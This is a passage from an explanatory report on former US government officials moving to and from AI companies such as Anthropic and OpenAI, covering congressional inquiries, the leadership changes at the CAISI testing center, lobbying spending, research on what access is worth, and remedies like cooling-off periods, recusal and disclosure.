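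That defense is weaker for the end of his time in office. By January 2025, when the AI diffusion rule came out, Anthropic was a leading AI developer and Buchanan was about to leave government, so any conversation about future work would matter far more then. But the documents concern his original recruitment, not his departure.

### Who paid the borrowed staff?

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised a broader version of the complaint on July 1, 2024, when he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation. Biden's AI executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House said they had finished those due within 180 days with only 150 new AI hires. Cruz suspected that fellows borrowed from outside organizations had done much of the work.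 The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* sets out his case, including his concern that the fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people."

He had a fair point about secrecy. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's personnel office, so Congress could not easily find out how many there were or who was paying for them. He asked for names, duties and copies of the agreements. Other senators had worried about this before AI became the issue. COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* describes an earlier inquiry into fellows paid by a non-profit that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, helped to fund.

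Cruz's claims about individuals were weaker. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, he relied on a New York Post article to accuse Moskovitz of paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. The officials he named as close to the industry were Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, formerly of Google DeepMind. He did not mention Anthropic or any of its three later recruits, and he wrongly called Christiano the head of the AI Safety Institute, which Kelly had been running since February.

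That September, Cruz also wrote to Matheny, who by then led the RAND Corporation, a research organization. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), Cruz asked him to explain RAND's role in drafting the executive order and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the federal government.

Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll, and the government reimbursed the university for his salary and benefits at the end of each month. Taxpayers bore the cost, as they would have if the White House had hired him directly, so his paperwork does not fit the claim that a donor was secretly paying for a government official. The arrangement, which was neither hidden nor unusual, let him keep his university post.

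Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His statements alone don't establish whether he was impartial, but the newspaper itself acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean that the center or its donors had dictated his views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

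A real concern about donor influence remains, which the article also raises. One very rich couple paid for almost an entire research center, two of its leading figures took White House jobs, and their views on chips became national policy. People who share a wealthy donor's opinions have a better chance of reaching government than people who don't. This would be a problem even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

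To show that Buchanan made policy for a future employer, someone would need to establish when he and Anthropic first discussed a job and what he did in office after that. The federal conflict-of-interest law also covers companies with which an official is negotiating for a job, so talks before January 2025 could be serious. A change in his advice after the talks began would be even stronger evidence. If he argued for chip controls before Anthropic existed and continued to afterward, the simplest explanation is that he believed in them. A decision that favored Anthropic over OpenAI or Google would also support the claim, but the chip controls did not do that.

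### The researcher who almost ran the testing center

In April 2026 a researcher moved the other way, from Anthropic into government. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed institute that Kelly had once led. The department soon replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

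Relations between Anthropic and the White House were improving at the time. Amodei had just met the White House chief of staff and other officials to discuss Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and the White House called the talks productive, according to AM 920 The Answer's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO*. Some of Trump's supporters disliked this. PJ Media's opinion article *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* warned that the former Biden officials at the company had brought their "worldview" with them, but didn't name any of the officials.

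The Commerce Department never gave a specific reason for dropping Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

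The two versions are compatible, and the Post's is believable, although no official has confirmed it on the record. Burns had not hidden his job at Anthropic, which his LinkedIn profile listed from December 2024, so the Commerce Department must have known about it, and it was presumably the White House that was surprised. The accounts differ on how far his appointment had progressed. The Post said officials asked him to resign as director, while Mitchell wrote that he was still being onboarded when the department picked Fall.

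One reasonable argument against appointing Burns was that CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a director who had just left Anthropic might favor it or appear to. Officials in this position usually sell any shares in their former employer and stay out of decisions about it. Neither report says that anyone discussed these steps with Burns, or that a conflict of interest was the objection. If the Post is right, his link to Anthropic in particular was enough to disqualify him, even though the same administration had given Sacks ethics waivers.

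Replacing Burns did not bring the center stability. Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

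## Criticism from the left and hiring across the industry, later in 2026

In August 2026 the hires came under attack from the left. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that has also criticized Sacks over his investments, began publishing a list of senior Biden officials who had gone to work in AI. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had 98 names in its first version, dated August 3, and more than 100 a week later.

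The group's researchers searched for people who had held senior posts in Biden's executive branch and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority from titles and duties, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records.

The Revolving Door Project defines an AI company very broadly. Besides firms that build chatbots, the definition covers chipmakers, defense developers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI startups. The group widened it slightly in the first week by adding "investment firms" to the venture capital category in the August 10 version, so some of the increase may come from that change.

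Two days later, the Revolving Door Project's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) gave figures for the best-known companies. OpenAI had hired 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the data contractor Palantir 3. Together they had hired 48, so more than half of the people on the list worked elsewhere.

Anthropic's 14 include Chhabra, two other former National Security Council staff, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, and Joel Meyer, who worked on the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Buchanan probably isn't among the 14, because the group counts employees and board members but not outside advisers. Either way, Anthropic had many more Biden officials than the three Sacks complained about.

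OpenAI has the most former Biden officials, but not necessarily the most relative to its size. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had 6,000 employees and Anthropic 3,000, OpenAI would have 3.7 Biden officials per thousand employees and Anthropic 4.7. Meta, with tens of thousands of employees, would be far below both. Policy team size would be an even better basis for comparison, since few former officials are hired as programmers.

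The list also has no comparable count of Republicans at the same companies, so it can't show which party a company prefers. It omits the number of Biden officials who went to banks, law firms or universities, which would help readers judge whether 100 is a lot.

### The opposite complaint from Sacks's

The group accuses AI companies of buying future influence. It chose these officials because they are likely to hold power again under a Democratic president. It argues that such a president should not give senior posts to people from AI companies, especially in AI policy or government purchasing, where former employees of the companies would be writing the rules and awarding the contracts.

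Sacks and the Revolving Door Project expected some of the same people to have opposite effects. Sacks thought Biden's officials would help Anthropic get stricter rules that its competitors couldn't afford, while the group thinks they will help the industry get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts."

The Revolving Door Project also applies its objection to both parties. Its series on "AI villains" profiles Dean Ball, who went from Trump's White House to OpenAI. When OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's top Democrat, the group complained in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer’s Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (2026) that powerful families "regardless of party" had become entangled with the companies.

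Sacks had singled out Anthropic, although OpenAI was also hiring former Biden officials. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* names four of them, including two from the office that ran the government's chip manufacturing program. This suggests that the White House objected mainly to Anthropic's policy positions and used the hires as a further reason to criticize the company. OpenAI also drew some criticism. The activist Katie Miller, whose husband is a top Trump adviser, called it "Woke AI" for hiring a former aide to Hillary Clinton, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's marketing chief answered that some of the company's executives supported Trump.

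The group's evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic fought the state-law moratorium and backed SB 53, so it is a poor example of an industry seeking lax rules. The argument about contracts and favors fits better, since Anthropic sells to federal agencies and has joined OpenAI in pushing for faster data center permits. The newsletter's most damaging example is about OpenAI, whose partners in two trade groups lobbied against a California bill to limit children's access to chatbots. The newsletter doesn't connect any of OpenAI's 22 officials to that campaign.

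Some people on the list also have jobs with little obvious connection to lobbying. One of Meta's nine manages its child safety project. A former official in such a job might still return to government sympathetic to the company, which is part of the group's worry, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the official helps "shore up" the company's political power today.

### Recruits from Trump's administrations

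Both companies were also hiring Republicans. On February 13, 2026, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and a former executive at Microsoft and General Motors, to its board of directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cited his record in "technology, public service, and governance," according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). The appointment didn't keep Trump from ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude two weeks later.

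Ball, who had helped draft the AI Action Plan that Amodei praised in 2025, was OpenAI's best-known recruit from the second Trump administration. He now leads a team working on OpenAI's policy for its most advanced models and on how the company governs itself, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball often criticizes the industry and the government in public, so he isn't an obvious choice for a company that only wanted a friendly lobbyist. CNBC reported in October that Anthropic had also recruited Sihao Huang from Trump's administration, and that OpenAI had recruited Thomas Lind and Peter Bowman-Davis.

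The closest parallel to Kelly's move came on November 2, when OpenAI announced it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that Driscoll would advise the company's public and private partners on using AI for national security. In office, he had pushed for the military to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a policy that benefits companies like OpenAI. As with Buchanan and chip controls, the simplest explanation is that he believed in the policy. But anyone who finds Buchanan's record suspicious has at least as much reason to suspect Driscoll's, because he changed jobs so quickly and his new employer wants military business.

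Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring important officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. But Driscoll reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Hegseth before leaving, so he may have few allies in the Pentagon's leadership.

Amodei's 2025 claim that every major AI company hired from both parties therefore looks stronger by late 2026. The balance is still hard to measure, because nobody has searched for Trump's former officials as systematically as the Revolving Door Project searched for Biden's. Trump's second administration also hasn't ended, so most of its officials still have their jobs.

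### Lobbying and the 2028 candidates

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown much faster than the number of former officials it employs. It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about five times what it spent in all of 2024. The Revolving Door Project says Anthropic paid $1.54 million to outside firms, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. The two figures probably overlap, because a company's own total normally includes what it pays outside lobbyists.

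The table compares the two companies. The quarterly figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Biden officials on the August list | 22 | 14 |
| Recruits from Trump's administrations named above | Ball, Lind, Bowman-Davis, Driscoll | Liddell, Huang |
| Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
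| Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

Neither comes close to Meta, which spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But the AI developers are catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

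Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, and met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In May the company also gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Spending that much on Republicans suggests that the company was not relying on Biden's former staff to get what it wanted.

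Anthropic's own job advertisement is the clearest evidence that it wants influence over the next administration. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in October the company was looking for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for 2028. The new team will identify likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms," and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. It will also run the company's political funding and plan for the transition, when a new president fills thousands of jobs.

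Bruce Freed, who runs the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had never seen a company do this so formally. He saw it as an attempt to shape regulation or stave it off. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, called it the start of a relationship with whoever is in the White House in 2029.

That is very close to what critics said the Biden hires were for, except that Anthropic is doing it openly and with both parties. Combining education with political money is uncomfortable because a candidate may find it hard to treat a briefing from a possible donor as neutral advice.

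### What companies get from former officials

The best-known test of what clients pay former officials for is *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen. They used lobbying disclosures to track congressional staffers who became lobbyists, and looked at what happened when the member each had worked for left office.

When a senator retired or lost an election, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24% on average. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a friend in office, which suggests that clients had been paying for more than knowledge.

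This is strong evidence that access is worth money. It doesn't show that the clients got the laws they wanted. Connections may also account for more than 24% of a lobbyist's value, since most lobbyists know more than one politician.

The result applies only partly to Anthropic's hires. Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan came from the executive branch, and none of them appeared among the company's registered lobbyists through early 2026. The timing also fits the critics' argument poorly, because Anthropic hired Kelly and Chhabra after Biden had left office, when the 2012 study suggests their connections would lose value.

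Buying influence could still make sense as a bet on the next Democratic president, since parties return to power even though senators who leave office rarely do. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress by October 2026, which made the bet look better. It was still a slow and expensive bet, and in the meantime the company would have been paying for the officials' expertise whether or not it cared about that expertise.

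Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tried to separate expertise from connections in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know to new committees, even when the subject changes, which an expert would have less reason to do. They also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listened to. Lobbyists earned a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise. But a lobbyist's job is to talk to politicians, and the premium may be quite different for someone who runs a program for non-profits.

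Research on AI policy itself is thinner. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which questions policymakers take up), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Recruiting officials was not among the six most-mentioned channels of influence. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others, a concern closer to the Revolving Door Project's than to Sacks's. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how often capture happens.

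### The case for hiring them anyway

Very few people have run a government program for testing AI models or designed export controls on chips, and nearly all of them learned to do it in government. Companies also have few places outside the intelligence services to find people who understand foreign spies. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from those services because foreign spies were targeting them.

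Biden's political appointees also had to find new jobs, because such appointees normally leave with their president. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out non-political officials who had planned to stay, but it replies that "the private sector is not just AI" and that people with such good credentials have other choices. That is true, but someone who has spent years on AI policy would have to leave the field for reasons that have nothing to do with their own conduct.

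If expertise is scarce, though, every hire may leave the government with less of it. The government lost very little expertise to the hiring of Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan, as the new administration was unlikely to keep them in charge of policies it wanted to reverse. Lind, by contrast, was head of policy for the national cyber director when Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his planned exit would further deplete the administration's technical expertise.

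### Possible remedies

A longer cooling-off period is the most familiar remedy. Its supporters could put more emphasis on the fact that it would hinder a company that wants access but barely affect one that wants expertise, because the new employee can do the work without calling former colleagues. But even a two-year period that began in January 2025 would end in January 2027, two years before a new president takes office, so it would not address the Revolving Door Project's main worry. It would also have to cover behind-the-scenes advice.

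Recusal, in which officials step aside from decisions affecting a company they have ties to, is better suited to people who return to government. Biden's ethics pledge barred new appointees from matters closely related to their former employers for two years. A similar rule would let a future president use Chhabra's knowledge of China without letting him decide on an Anthropic contract.

Paul Christiano's position shows where recusal gets difficult. He led AI safety work at the government's testing center, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which oversees the company. He remains a technical adviser at the Commerce Department and has agreed to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). But OpenAI has only a few serious competitors, so his advice on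 how strictly to test Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI as much as advice about OpenAI itself. If he also recused himself from work on those competitors, he would have very little left to do.

The Revolving Door Project's remedy avoids this problem by keeping people from the industry out of senior posts altogether. It is simple to apply, but it would shut out some of the people best able to spot a company's tricks, including any who left because they disliked what they saw. A president who followed it would need another source of expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend building more expertise inside government and in independent organizations, which would also make agencies less dependent on what companies tell them. This is probably the best long-term answer, but it's slow, and government salaries are far below what AI companies pay.

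Better disclosure would be easier than any of these. The STOCK Act of 2012 already requires officials who file public financial reports to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, but agencies don't routinely publish the notices. If agencies released them after an official left, anyone could compare the dates with the decisions the official was making at the time. If Kelly had to file a notice, it could show whether she was already negotiating with Anthropic while she ran the institute that tested its models.
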